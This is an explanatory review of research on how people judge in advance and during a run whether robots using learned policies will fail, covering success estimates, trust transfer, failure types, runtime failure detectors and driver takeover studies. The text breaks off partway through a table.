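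For example, suppose every move costs a delivery robot 1 point and crossing mud costs an extra *m* points. It can reach its destination in four moves through one patch of mud or in six moves on dry ground. If it takes the dry route, then

4 + m ≥ 6

so the mud costs at least 2 points. On another map the dry route takes eight moves, and the robot goes through the mud instead. That means 4 + m ≤ 8, so the mud costs at most 4 points. After two demonstrations, a learner can already predict that the robot will make a detour of one extra move to avoid mud but not one of five.

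Lee and colleagues found that people predicted a robot's actions better when lessons gradually became harder and when they received feedback on practice tests, but there seemed to be a limit to how well people learned complicated policies. Narayan wanted to know whether mistakes would help, because school pupils who explain and correct wrong solutions in mathematics often remember more later.

Thirty-nine people learned the policies of two robots in grid worlds, which are maps divided into squares. One was a taxi that delivered a package while avoiding mud, and the other could reach its destination more cheaply by picking up a skateboard. All participants saw the same demonstrations and the same maps in the practice tests, but did different exercises with them:

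| Group | Practice exercise | First session | Returned later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Predict the robot's path | 14 | 12 |
| Self-explanation | Predict the path and explain the answer | 13 | 8 |
| Erroneous example | Explain why a path is wrong, then correct it and explain the correction | 12 | 10 |

Narayan based the wrong paths on common mistakes people made in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Anyone who answered a practice test incorrectly saw the right path beside their own. Participants predicted the robots' paths on new maps at the end of the session and again 24 to 36 hours later.

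The groups did not differ significantly on either test, whether Narayan counted exactly correct paths or measured how much worse each predicted path was than the best one. Between the two tests, the control group's average number of correct paths fell slightly, while the other two groups' averages rose. In the abstract, Narayan presents this as better retention, but the groups' changes did not differ significantly either. With as few as eight people in a group at the second test, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps as many as 40.

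Of the 25 people in the two groups that wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and rewards, as the teaching method assumes. These 15 generally predicted the robots' paths better than people who copied earlier demonstrations or merely restated the goal. Reasoning this way may help, or people who are better at the task may tend to reason this way.

Even a clear benefit would not have shown whether such lessons help people predict failures, because the robot always took the best path. The wrong paths in the lessons reflected people's misunderstandings of the robot. Participants were learning to predict its actions, so the better they learned, the more they would expect it to succeed.

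Grid worlds also make the robot unusually easy to predict. The taxi's map had only 12 squares, and a person who knew how routes were scored could find its path by comparing a few of them. Participants still found the skateboard robot significantly harder to predict at first, because its alternative routes had closer scores. A robot arm can move in far more ways, and a grasp can fail because the robot has misjudged the position of a cup, which knowing its priorities would not reveal.

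## Judging beforehand whether a robot will succeed at a task

A person giving a robot a task needs to judge whether it can finish the task, usually before the robot has moved.

### Why a robot's failures are hard to place

A robot's actions change the situation it has to deal with next, whereas a classifier's answer about one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. If the gripper closes slightly off-centre, for example, the robot must then put down a tilted cup. A policy trained to imitate people may have few examples of this in its training data, because people tend to hold the cup straight when giving demonstrations.

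Errors build up over a long task even when one error does not make the next more likely. Suppose a task has 20 stages and the robot has a 98% chance of completing each one, whatever happened earlier. Its chance of completing the whole task is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

or about 67%. With a 97% chance at each stage, it would be 54%. Few observers could tell 98% from 97% by watching a single stage, yet over the whole task the difference is between failing a third of the time and failing nearly half of the time. To complete 95% of its runs, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.7% at every stage.

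The stages of a real task are rarely independent. If small misalignments carry over and raise the chance of failure from 2% per stage in the first ten stages to 4% per stage in the last ten, overall success falls to 54%. A robot that can pick up a carrot it has dropped will succeed more often than the product of its stage success rates.

In the independent case, even a person who knew the 67% figure could not tell which stage to watch, because the chance of the run failing at a given stage falls only from 2% at the first to 1.4% at the last. But most real tasks have some harder stages, such as the grasp, that an observer can watch.

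In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between an estimate of success made from the first camera image and one that software updates as the robot works. They consider the updated estimate important because failures often become visible only after the robot has started. This limits any advance judgement. If a robot succeeds in four out of five attempts from what looks like the same starting position, nobody can tell from that position which attempt will fail.

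### Testing the 61.9% figure

Sheidlower and colleagues studied how well people without robotics expertise could predict whether real robots would succeed at a task. They recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101, excluding those who didn't finish or consistently failed checks that they had read the information. The 16 tasks, such as closing an oven door or moving a banana from a sink to a stove, came from published evaluations of three learned systems.

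For each task, participants saw the request, a picture of the robot before it moved, and up to four pieces of information:

- the robot's estimated success rate for the task
- the robot's estimate of how it was most likely to fail
- its past success rate on a similar task
- a description of how it had failed at that similar task

Each participant saw all 16 combinations of these, from none to all four, paired at random with the tasks. They rated their confidence and then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the outcome at random, with the probability of success equal to the robot's real success rate on that task.

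Sheidlower and colleagues presented the robots' real success rates as the robots' own estimates. Participants who saw an estimate therefore had the exact probability of success for the attempt they were about to watch, which no existing robot could guarantee.

Only this estimate significantly improved people's predictions, and those who saw it were right 61.9% of the time. Someone who always expected success would be right 65.9% of the time, which is the average of the published success rates for the 16 tasks. One task had a rate of 100%, seven had 80%, one had 75%, two had 70%, one had 60%, two had 40% and two had 20%. The best possible strategy is to expect success on the 12 tasks with rates above 50% and failure on the other four, which would be right about 75.9% of the time.

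People who had the exact odds therefore did no better than if they had always expected success, and probably slightly worse. Chance could explain part of the gap. Each participant saw the estimate for eight tasks, for about 800 predictions in total, and the share of successes among that many videos could easily differ from 65.9% by three points.

A more important reason for caution is that Sheidlower and colleagues inferred participants' predictions, rather than asking for them, from responses to the statement "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task." They counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as predicting success, and every other answer, including "neutral", as predicting failure. Someone who reads that a robot succeeds 70% of the time might reasonably answer "neutral" while still thinking the robot will probably succeed.

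The published rates also show how much this scoring could matter. The table gives the expected results for four ways of using the estimate.

| When the person is confident of success | Predictions that are right | Share of failures expected | Share of successes doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 65.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Rate above 50% | 75.9% | 51% | 11% |
| Rate of 80% or more | 66.6% | 74% | 37% |
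| Never | 34.1% | 100% | 100% |

Someone can understand the estimates correctly and still expect success only when the estimate is 80% or more. This person has nearly the same accuracy as someone who always expects success, but anticipates about three-quarters of the failures. One participant said that an estimate below 70% "felt iffy", so some people probably did require a high estimate. The 61.9% result could come from well-informed caution, poor use of the estimates, or both. Counting the failures people expected and the successes they doubted would help to distinguish these explanations.

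The higher a robot's estimated success rate, the more comfortable people were with having it do the task at home. When they expressed the highest confidence in a robot, by answering "strongly agree", its estimated success rate averaged about 76%. Sheidlower and colleagues see this as a possible sign of miscalibration, since a robot with that rate fails about one time in four. But "strongly agree" is not a probability, and some people may choose it whenever they think a robot will probably succeed.

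In other settings, always predicting failure would usually be right. In *RoboDyna* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, the best learned policy completed 14% of the attempts that the researchers also gave to people, so this strategy would be right 86% of the time. The 12 people, who all had a background in robotics, completed 50.2% by remote control, so even a correct prediction of failure doesn't guarantee that an operator can do the job instead.

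### When a similar task misleads

When a robot has never tried a task, the nearest evidence is its past success rate on a similar one. In the online study, 84% of participants agreed that this rate was useful, more than for any other kind of information, but it did not significantly improve their predictions.

The appendix to the study suggests why. Three members of the researchers' laboratory had matched each task with the most similar of the others, judging by the skills they required. The matches often had very different success rates:

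| Requested task | Its success rate | Similar task | Its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can of soup in the refrigerator | 80% | Put a bottle of tea in the refrigerator door | 20% |
| Close an oven door | 80% | Push down a toaster lever | 20% |
| Put a carrot on a plate | 40% | Put a salt shaker on a plate | 75% |
| Wipe a cutting board | 100% | Push down a toaster lever | 20% |

A participant who predicted success whenever the similar task's success rate was above 50%, and failure otherwise, would have been right about 49% of the time over all 16 tasks, much less often than someone who ignored the information. The correlation between a task's success rate and that of its similar task was about −0.5, so a higher rate on one tended to go with a lower rate on the other.

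That result is probably specific to these 16 tasks. Some matches also compared different robots, with one system closing the oven door and another working the toaster. Most of the rates came from only five attempts. Four successes in five attempts are consistent with a long-run success rate from about 28% to 99%, and the difference between the soup and the tea could be due to chance. Users can't tell how uncertain an "80%" rate is unless the number of attempts appears beside it, as it did in the study.

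Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, examined how 32 people carried their expectations from one task to another. In one part of the experiment, a real robot picked up household objects and moved around a room. In the other, participants sat in a virtual self-driving car that parked and drove through junctions. They watched two successes or two failures and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they trusted the robot or car to do those tasks and three others.

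Trust carried over most strongly between tasks of the same kind. After people watched the household robot do one task, their trust in it for another task of the same kind differed from their trust for the observed task by an average of 0.28 points, compared with 1.78 points for a different kind of task. Trust also carried over more readily from hard tasks to easy ones than the reverse. Among people who had watched the car succeed, trust differed by 1.25 points when the new task was easier and 2.43 points when it was harder. After failures, distrust seemed to carry over more readily to harder tasks, but the evidence for this was weak.

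Soh and colleagues then built models of this process. In one, every task has a position in an imagined space, and the similarity of two tasks is

similarity = e^(−d²)

where *d* is the distance between them. Two tasks half a unit apart have a similarity of 0.78, so seeing a robot fail at one greatly reduces trust in it for the other. At two units apart, the similarity is 0.02 and the failure has almost no effect. Distance is the same in both directions, so similarity alone can't explain why trust passes more easily from hard tasks to easy ones. The researchers therefore gave the model a starting expectation for each task, which is lower for tasks that look difficult. Evidence from an easy task then has more doubt to overcome.

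These models predicted people's trust in new tasks better than earlier models that treated trust as a single number. But they describe how people think tasks are related, and a learned policy's strengths may be quite different from what people expect. One participant trusted the robot with a can of chips because it was similar in shape to a soda bottle the robot had already handled. The same reasoning, though sensible, would have failed with the soup can and the tea bottle. The experiment could not test whether such inferences were correct, because the researchers had programmed every success and failure in advance.

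A robot's success rate on a task may not carry over to the same task in a different room. *HARP-Bench* (2026), which tests robot policies around simulated people, reports that one policy emptied a bin without a collision 21% of the time when a person was merely present and 16% when the person interrupted. The difference is small, but a success rate measured in an empty laboratory would not indicate either figure.

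### What a description of the failure adds

Seven of the 16 tasks in the online study had the same 80% success rate, but their most likely failures were very different. With the soup, the robot grasped the can and then stopped. With the orange, it failed to grip and left the orange in the bowl. With a pot, it could not get a proper hold and pushed the pot around the stove towards the edge. It sometimes dropped a pan lid back onto the pan. When it tried to lift a banana from a sink, it could drive its gripper into the sink.

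A person can ignore the orange and should probably stand next to the pot. The success rate gives no reason to treat them differently.

Failure descriptions did not significantly improve participants' binary predictions. This is unsurprising, since people can't infer much about how often a robot fails from knowing how it fails. A better test of the descriptions would ask people what was about to go wrong, or measure whether they intervened at the right moment. Sheidlower and colleagues did neither, so the evidence for the descriptions comes from participants' opinions. Of the 101 participants, 63% agreed that the robot's estimate of how it might fail was useful, and 71% said the same of real failures on similar tasks. Unlike high success rates, the descriptions did not make people more comfortable with the robot.

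Participants felt better informed with each extra type of information, but only one type improved their predictions, so their opinions about what helped are not fully reliable. Some made more specific requests, asking how severe a failure could be, what it might damage and whether the robot could recover. Describing the most likely failure only partly answers these questions, because the worst failure may be a different one. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that developers report both the most likely failure and the worst one.

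They also ran a short study with 14 people and a physical robot arm in the lobby of a university building. The arm repeatedly tried to put soup cans on a shelf, using a policy that had learned this one task from demonstrations. It usually succeeded, but sometimes hovered over a can, pushed one into the shelf or dropped one on the table. Participants rated the four types of information and said what else they would want to know, but made no predictions. Most found all four types useful. Their ratings did not differ significantly between types, but a study of 14 people could detect only a large difference.

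Being near the robot may have made the consequences of failure more vivid. One person worried about the damage a dropped can would do to a ceramic tile floor, and another asked whether a failure could hurt anyone. Several wanted to know how much space the robot needed, a question nobody had raised online.

### How one failure changes expectations

Owners also learn from failures they see. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the type of failure affects how reliable a robot seems. It sorted failures into slips, lapses and mistakes, a classification from research on human error. In a slip, the robot has the right plan but executes it wrongly. In a lapse, it loses track of a good plan and stops making progress. In a mistake, it carries out the wrong plan.

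The 326 participants watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in the trash. Before each of three videos, they bet on either the robot or a coin toss, and each lost bet cost them $2 of their $10 payment. Betting on the robot makes sense only if it seems more than 50% likely to succeed. Participants also rated their confidence in each bet from 1 to 5. The researchers measured perceived reliability by counting this rating as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin. If someone bets on the robot with a confidence of 3, sees it fail and then bets on the coin with a confidence of 2, their perceived reliability score changes by −5.

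The first video showed a success, a failure, or a failure immediately followed by a success. The table shows how much the average score changed after that video.

| What went wrong | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse: froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
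| Mistake: put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |

For people who saw only a success, the change was +1.31. Each group had about 30 people, and the evidence that the five failures had different effects is weak, falling just short of the significance threshold after correction for multiple tests (q = 0.068). When the robot went on to succeed, the type of failure made no detectable difference.

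When the robot failed with the thermos, 42% of participants thought it had succeeded, although the bottle was still on the table. They had no reason to lower their expectations, which explains the thermos result. After discovering this, Violette and colleagues added the stapler and the marker so that the mistakes would be harder to miss. Some participants who saw the stapler go into the trash still gave the robot credit for how it handled the object. One was confident in its abilities but unsure that it would pick up the right item.

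Slips may not deserve the largest loss of confidence. A policy that confuses a thermos with a bottle may well do it again whenever both are on the table, while a slip may depend on a tiny difference in the grasp. If so, people lose the most confidence after a failure that is less likely to recur. The experiment can't settle this because the robot had no failure rate of its own: a person controlled it remotely in every video and acted out each success and failure. The researchers did not tell participants that the robot was remotely controlled.

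Confidence recovered quickly once everyone had seen the robot succeed in the second and third videos. After those videos, 95% of participants chose the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Average confidence was 3.88 among those who had first seen an unrecovered failure and 4.58 among the rest. Choosing the robot was reasonable for both groups. If we assume at the start that every success rate is equally likely, the chance of success on the next attempt is 60% after one failure and two successes, and 80% after three successes. But three attempts are very little evidence, because even a robot that fails a third of the time would succeed twice in a row 44% of the time.

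### When the robot reports its own chances

A robot could in principle estimate its own chance of success and tell its user. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this with 155 online participants, who had to get a simulated robot across a grid world containing obstacles, debris that knocked it off course and craters that ended the mission. They could let the robot drive, drive it themselves or abort, and could switch control at any time.

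Before a mission, the robot simulated the task 100 times. Each simulated run earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater and lost 1 for every move. The robot then compared the average contribution of runs that scored above zero with that of runs that scored below zero. For example, if 70% of runs averaged +80 points and 30% averaged −110, the comparison would be

0.7 × 80 = 56 against 0.3 × 110 = 33

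which favours the robot. The software turned the result into one of five reports, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. Such a report is not a success rate, because it also depends on how good or bad the outcomes are. If the failures in the example had averaged −200 points, the comparison would have been 56 against 60, although the robot would still have succeeded in 70% of the runs.

Missions failed significantly less often when the robot gave these reports than when it gave none. Participants also aborted more missions, which accounts for some of the drop in failures. They lost 3 bonus points for aborting a mission and 5 for failing one, so aborting was better than letting the robot continue only if failure seemed more than 60% likely. Participants could also drive the robot themselves, losing 0.1 points per move, and did so more when the robot reported low confidence.

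Some participants received random assessments in place of the robot's own, yet they still tended to take control after a bad report and leave the robot alone after a good one. They could not check a report before the mission, and had only a few missions in which to discover that the reports were meaningless. An advance estimate can therefore worsen a supervisor's decisions as easily as improve them. In *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) also found that self-assessments helped operators understand when to rely on a robot in a navigation task.

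A grid-world robot can simulate its task because it has a model of how the world works. Robot foundation models often lack such a model, so researchers look for signs of confidence in the policy itself. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) covers policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. For each part of a movement, such as how far to turn the wrist, these policies choose from a list of options with probabilities. The robot's confidence is the average probability of the chosen options, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a confidence of 0.8. Zollo and Zemel mainly compared the robot's confidence before its first movement with how often it went on to complete the task.

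Confidence in a movement is only a rough substitute for confidence in the task. A robot could have high confidence in every movement while reaching for the wrong bottle. In simulations with four policies, Zollo and Zemel found that confidence was too high for some parts of a movement and too low for others. They reduced the error by correcting the confidence for each part separately. Averaging the robot's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction, such as "pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug", also reduced the error.

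Good calibration would not solve the problem that participants had in the study of 16 household tasks, where the estimates were exactly right. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* treats the robot's self-assessment, its communication of that assessment and the person's understanding of it as separate stages, each of which needs its own measurements. A robot can assess itself well while its user still misjudges what an 80% chance means for the pot on the stove.

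An advance estimate also goes out of date. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot that assesses a route before debris falls across it. The paper's robot keeps comparing its observations with its simulations' predictions, and recalculates its chances of success when the two differ too much.

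## Seeing a failure coming while the robot is running

Once a robot is moving, its supervisor can watch for signs of failure instead of relying only on a success estimate made before the task. Suppose an arm has to lift a full cup. At four seconds the gripper closes too near the rim, at six the cup starts to tilt, and at seven it slips out. Anticipating the failure means predicting the drop from the grasp at four seconds, whereas detecting it means reacting to the slip at seven.

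The first supervisor has a lead time of three seconds, the interval between the prediction and the failure. The second has only as long as the cup takes to fall. An accuracy figure for predictions means little without a lead time, because almost anyone could predict the drop at 6.9 seconds, when it is too late to prevent. The point at which the robot has failed also depends on its job. If it has to keep the coffee level, the tilt at six seconds is already a failure.

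### Signs of trouble

Visible warnings include a poor grasp and an odd approach, such as an arm heading for the pot before it has picked up the carrot. Hesitation may also be a warning. *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023) gives the example of a robot that shakes back and forth before it falls over. The dataset consists of webcam recordings of people watching robots and humans fail. When a failure was predictable, viewers' reactions sometimes began before it happened and built up slowly, though some people never reacted.

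A warning sign is useful only if it is more common in runs that fail than in runs that succeed. Hesitation may not meet that standard, because a robot can pause and still complete the task, as one did in some of Violette and colleagues' videos. Other failures may give no visible sign. For example, a gripper's fingers can hide a weak hold until the object slips.

### Stopping the video before the outcome

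Researchers can test whether people see a failure coming by stopping a video early and asking viewers how it will end. *Bad Idea, Right?* (Parreira, Gowdru Lingaraju and colleagues, 2024) did this with 30 short videos of people and robots. One stopped as a person swinging on a rope approached a tree branch. Participants said whether it would end "well" or "poorly" and then watched the rest. Some of the bad endings were easy to foresee and others were surprising.

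Parreira and colleagues did not report how often the 29 people in their analysis predicted the outcome correctly, or how long before the outcome the videos stopped. They wanted to know whether a robot could read people's expectations from their faces. Twelve of 17 facial movements, such as lowering the brow, differed significantly in intensity between people who expected a bad ending and people who expected a good one. But software using facial movements correctly identified what a participant had predicted only 51% to 55% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 58–60% when the researchers kept only the 14 people who visibly reacted.

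A 2026 competition used the same recordings. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) reports that study participants expected a bad ending in 402 of the 865 clips (46%). The organisers' software tried to identify which clips those were and scored 0.564, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

Pilot tests for the 2024 study revealed a problem with using published videos. A viewer might see someone about to jump from a high building and expect a disaster, but answer "well" because somebody had chosen to publish the video. The researchers then told participants to judge only by what they saw. A person supervising a robot has a different clue, the robot's usual failure rate, which may be far lower than the share of bad endings in a set of videos chosen for variety.

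*Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) tested people and models on a related task, predicting physical events in simulators. People were right 88% of the time on a manipulation task and 84% on a collision task, while the best of the models tested, which process both images and text, scored 51.3% and 40.2%. People are evidently good at predicting what a given push or lift will do, but to foresee a learned policy's failure, they must also predict which action the policy will take.

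There seems to be no published figure for how accurately and how far ahead people can predict a learned robot policy's failures from part of a run. Researchers could measure this by stopping recordings of the same runs at several points and counting how many failures people predict and how many false alarms they raise at each point.

### What observers register once an error is visible

Brain recordings give some idea of when an observer notices that a robot has gone wrong. Welke, Behncke and colleagues (2017), in *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation*, used scalp electrodes to record brain activity while people watched videos of a robot arm pouring orange juice. The arm moved identically in every video and only the amount of juice in the opaque container differed, so viewers could not tell from the movement whether the juice would spill. Software could distinguish spills from clean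 pours using most participants' brain signals, though often only slightly better than chance.

Behncke, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2017), in *The signature of robot action success in EEG signals*, raised the accuracy for pouring to 75% with a different kind of software. The juice first became visible between 2.6 and 3.2 seconds into the videos, and the most informative signals came at about 3.1 and 3.7 seconds. In a second task, where robots tried to pick up a ball, the software was right 62% of the time. The informative signals began abruptly at about 4.75 seconds, when viewers could first see whether the grasp was working, although the ball had not yet left the ground. In both tasks the brain signals followed visible evidence, so they show people noticing an error and aren't evidence that anyone expected it.

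### When people decide to step in

The timing of takeovers might reveal more about what people expect. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) built a mathematical model of the decision to intervene. In their example, a household robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person who expects a collision will probably take control, but is less likely to if the jar is plastic.

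In simplified form, the model is

P(intervene) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

The values are future rewards. The second value depends on the person's mental model of the robot, because the person must decide before seeing the robot's next action. The term *c* is the effort of intervening. Φ converts the result into a probability, which is 50% when the result is 0, 84% when it is 1 and 16% when it is −1. The full model also averages over the actions the person might take.

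Here is an invented example. Moving safely past the jar is worth 2 points, breaking a glass jar is worth −4 and knocking over a plastic one is worth 1. If the person thinks there is a 40% chance that the robot will hit the glass jar, the expected value of leaving it alone is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−4) = −0.4

With an effort of 1, the chance of intervening is Φ(2 + 0.4 − 1) = Φ(1.4), or about 92%. The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time.

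| Jar | Expected chance of a collision | Effort of intervening | Chance of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 40% | 1 | 92% |
| Plastic | 40% | 1 | 27% |
| Glass | 10% | 1 | 34% |
| Glass | 40% | 2 | 66% |

A person watching the plastic jar is as likely to expect a collision as one watching the glass jar, but intervenes much less often. Researchers therefore can't always treat a lack of intervention as a prediction of success. The model also assumes that people who expect serious harm usually act, but some drivers have watched a hazard approach and done nothing.

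Korkmaz and Bıyık use the model to train robots. If a person lets a motion continue, it was probably good enough, so the robot can learn from moments without intervention as well as from corrections. One neural network learns the policy while another learns the person's mental model of the robot. The method matched or beat five alternatives in simulated tasks, but the simulated people intervened according to the same model, so these results aren't evidence of how real people decide when to intervene.

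A better test used 10 real participants, who practised the controls and watched three runs of a robot arm trying to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. They then supervised further runs and could take control at any time. They intervened about 30–40% of the time, so always predicting "no intervention" would have been right about 60–70% of the time. The model's predictions were more accurate than that, and more accurate than those of a neural network trained on earlier interventions. This is some evidence that people weigh what they expect the robot to do against what they could do themselves.

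The study does not show that those expectations were accurate. The robot began with a policy that could not complete the task, so anyone who expected the first runs to fail would have been right. Participants who took control also never found out what the robot would have done next. Korkmaz and Bıyık list as a limitation their assumption that people have an accurate mental model of the policy. Three runs would give people little basis for forming such a model of a more capable robot.

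Another limitation is that the model accounts only for the current moment. A supervisor may see a bad grasp and wait for the robot to recover, or wait until an error is obvious but still easy to correct, so they may foresee a failure some time before they intervene.

### Automatic warnings

Software can look for signs that a person watching the robot cannot see. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a program that raises an alarm when the robot's observations are unlike those from earlier successful runs and, at the same time, the motions that the policy proposes are widely scattered.

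FIPER uses two neural networks to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. One has fixed random settings, so its outputs are arbitrary. The other learns to reproduce those outputs for observations from successful runs. It matches them on observations similar to those it learned from but not on unfamiliar ones, so FIPER uses the size of the mismatch as the score.

A policy may cope with an unfamiliar scene, such as one with a new size of block, so FIPER also checks the policy's proposed motions. Because these policies choose motions partly at random, FIPER can sample many proposals for the same moment and compare them.

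Suppose there is an obstacle ahead. In one case, five of ten proposals pass 10 centimetres to its left and five pass 10 centimetres to its right. In another, the ten are spread evenly from 9 centimetres left to 9 centimetres right, and several would hit it. Variance, a common measure of spread, is 100 in the first case and 33 in the second, so it ranks the harmless choice between left and right as more worrying. Entropy, which Huang and colleagues used to find critical states, gives the better ranking. It is 1 bit in the first case and 3.3 bits in the second if the program treats each position as a separate option.

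FIPER adds up both scores over a short recent period and raises an alarm only if each total exceeds its limit. It sets the limits from 10 to 50 successful runs and needs no examples of failure, which can be dangerous to collect. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, such as stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They changed the objects or starting positions to provoke failures. The results depended heavily on how they set the limits:

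| Limit on the scores | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, set for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% of maximum run length |
| Stricter, set for each moment | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| The same throughout the run | 59% | 13% | 45% |

The 91% figure therefore comes with false alarms in more than a third of the successful runs. With the looser limit, raising an alarm when either score was too high, rather than only when both were, caught virtually every failure but also flagged 95% of successes. Römer and colleagues chose the looser limit because it best balanced accuracy and speed across the five tasks. They report results on those same tasks, so the program may do somewhat worse on new ones.

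On a task with a one-minute limit, a correct alarm would come after 18 seconds on average. The researchers count a run as a failure if the robot hasn't completed the task by the end and don't measure when it first went wrong, so the alarm times don't show how much warning the alarms give before something goes wrong. For example, an alarm at 18 seconds could come after the robot had dropped a block at 15 seconds.

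Some detectors mostly recognise failures that are already under way. Römer and colleagues found that detectors which add up their scores over the whole run tend to identify failures because failed runs last longer. Such a detector can be accurate and still warn too late.

In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq (2026) tried a newer approach, using general-purpose models that interpret images and text. In three case studies, the models received video and records of the robot's movement and had to warn of unsafe situations before they occurred. Farooq concludes that such models can support early monitoring, but that the best configuration depends on whether the priority is accurate safety judgements, reliable confidence or timely warnings. Information about the robot's state and recent history helped with some models and measures but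 not others.

### How many alarms are real

Even a much more selective detector than FIPER would raise mostly false alarms if failures were rare. Suppose that 5% of runs fail and that a detector catches 91% of the failures while flagging only 10% of the successes. The 10% is an assumption. In 1,000 runs there would be

0.91 × 50 = 45.5 real alarms

0.10 × 950 = 95 false alarms

so about 32% of the alarms, or one in three, would be real. With FIPER's measured rates, one alarm in eight would be real under the looser limit and about one in five under either of the others.

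The tests that produced the measured rates used deliberately altered objects and positions, so there may be fewer false alarms in ordinary use. Römer and colleagues prove that, with either the stricter limit or the constant one, the chance of a false alarm in familiar conditions stays below a level the developer chooses. The proof does not cover the looser limit, and there is no equivalent guarantee about the share of failures caught.

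Tests with many failures can also make alarms seem more trustworthy than they would be in use. For the detector with the assumed 10% rate, 90% of alarms would be real if half of the runs failed, but only about 8% would be real if 1% of the runs failed.

If stopping always prevents the failure, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only when a failure does more harm than about 2.1 needless stops, or 7.3 with FIPER's looser limit. An operator might accept needless stops to save a pot sliding towards the edge of a stove, but not to avoid leaving an orange in a bowl.

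Operators could do better by looking at the robot before deciding whether to dismiss an alarm. If they could dismiss half of the false alarms in the first example without dismissing any real ones, about half of the remaining alarms would be real. That would require an ability to judge a run in progress, which the stopped-video experiments have yet to measure. When there is no alarm, only about one run in 190 would fail, compared with one in 20 overall.

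No published experiment seems to have tested such alarms with people supervising a learned robot policy. Römer and colleagues compared FIPER's alarms with how the runs ended, but did not involve operators. The closest evidence is the grid-world study by Conlon and colleagues, in which people acted on the robot's confidence reports even when the reports were random. New operators might similarly obey every alarm, and might start ignoring alarms once most had proved false. To find out, researchers would need to compare operators with and without alarms, counting the failures they prevented and the successful runs they interrupted.

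## Whether knowing the limits prevents surprise at takeover

An operator may know that a robot often drops glasses and still be surprised when it drops one. To avoid the surprise, the operator has to notice that the object on the table is glass, realise that the robot will not adjust its grip by itself, and take control before the glass slips.

Some invented numbers show how much can go wrong between knowing a limit and acting on it. Suppose that 95% of operators know the limit. Of those, 90% recognise that it applies now. Of those who recognise it, 80% expect the robot to do nothing about it, and 95% of that group act in time. The share who prevent the failure is

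0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.65

Teaching every operator the limit would raise this share only to 68%. If everyone who recognised the situation also understood that the robot would not deal with it, the share would rise to 81%.

The most direct evidence on these steps comes from driving studies, in which researchers can tell drivers what a car cannot do, let it drive well for a while and then stage a situation it cannot handle. The cars in the main experiments did not run on learned policies, and in some experiments a person secretly drove. Applying the results to people who supervise learned policies is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one where the result depends on what the driver expects of the car rather than on how the car works.

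### Drivers who looked at the hazard and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments that Volvo Cars researchers ran with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a car that drove itself reliably for 30 minutes. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. In the two experiments that produced the main result, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, even though they had received instructions about the system's limits and reminders to watch the road.

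*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same 76 drivers in more detail. Sixty had attended detailed classroom training and the other 16 had read written instructions. The examples of when they would have to step in included objects in the lane, which they later met. They also knew that they could steer or brake at any time.

Drivers could first see the object over a crest about 11 seconds before the test car would reach it. The lead car then hid it from about 8 seconds until the lead car swerved at about 3 seconds. The test car was travelling at up to 70 km/h and neither braked nor gave a warning.

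The researchers used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a person in the back seat, rather than a learned policy, drove the car while participants believed it was driving itself. This let them give every participant half an hour of nearly faultless "automation".

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the hazard but wrongly predicts that the car will deal with it. On this account, a driver can look at the road and hold the wheel without understanding that they need to act. Pipkorn and colleagues cite interviews in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said that, despite their training, they had expected the car to act, and 77% said they had not realised that they needed to act or had realised too late.

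Drivers gave these answers after the crash, and someone who has just hit a stationary car may prefer to say that their own car should have stopped. The explanation needs support from what drivers did before the impact.

### Testing other explanations

The numbers of crashes in different groups, from the analysis by Pipkorn and colleagues, are evidence against two alternative explanations. One is that drivers with their hands in their laps could not take hold of the wheel quickly enough. The other is that they saw the object too late.

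| Drivers | Number | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
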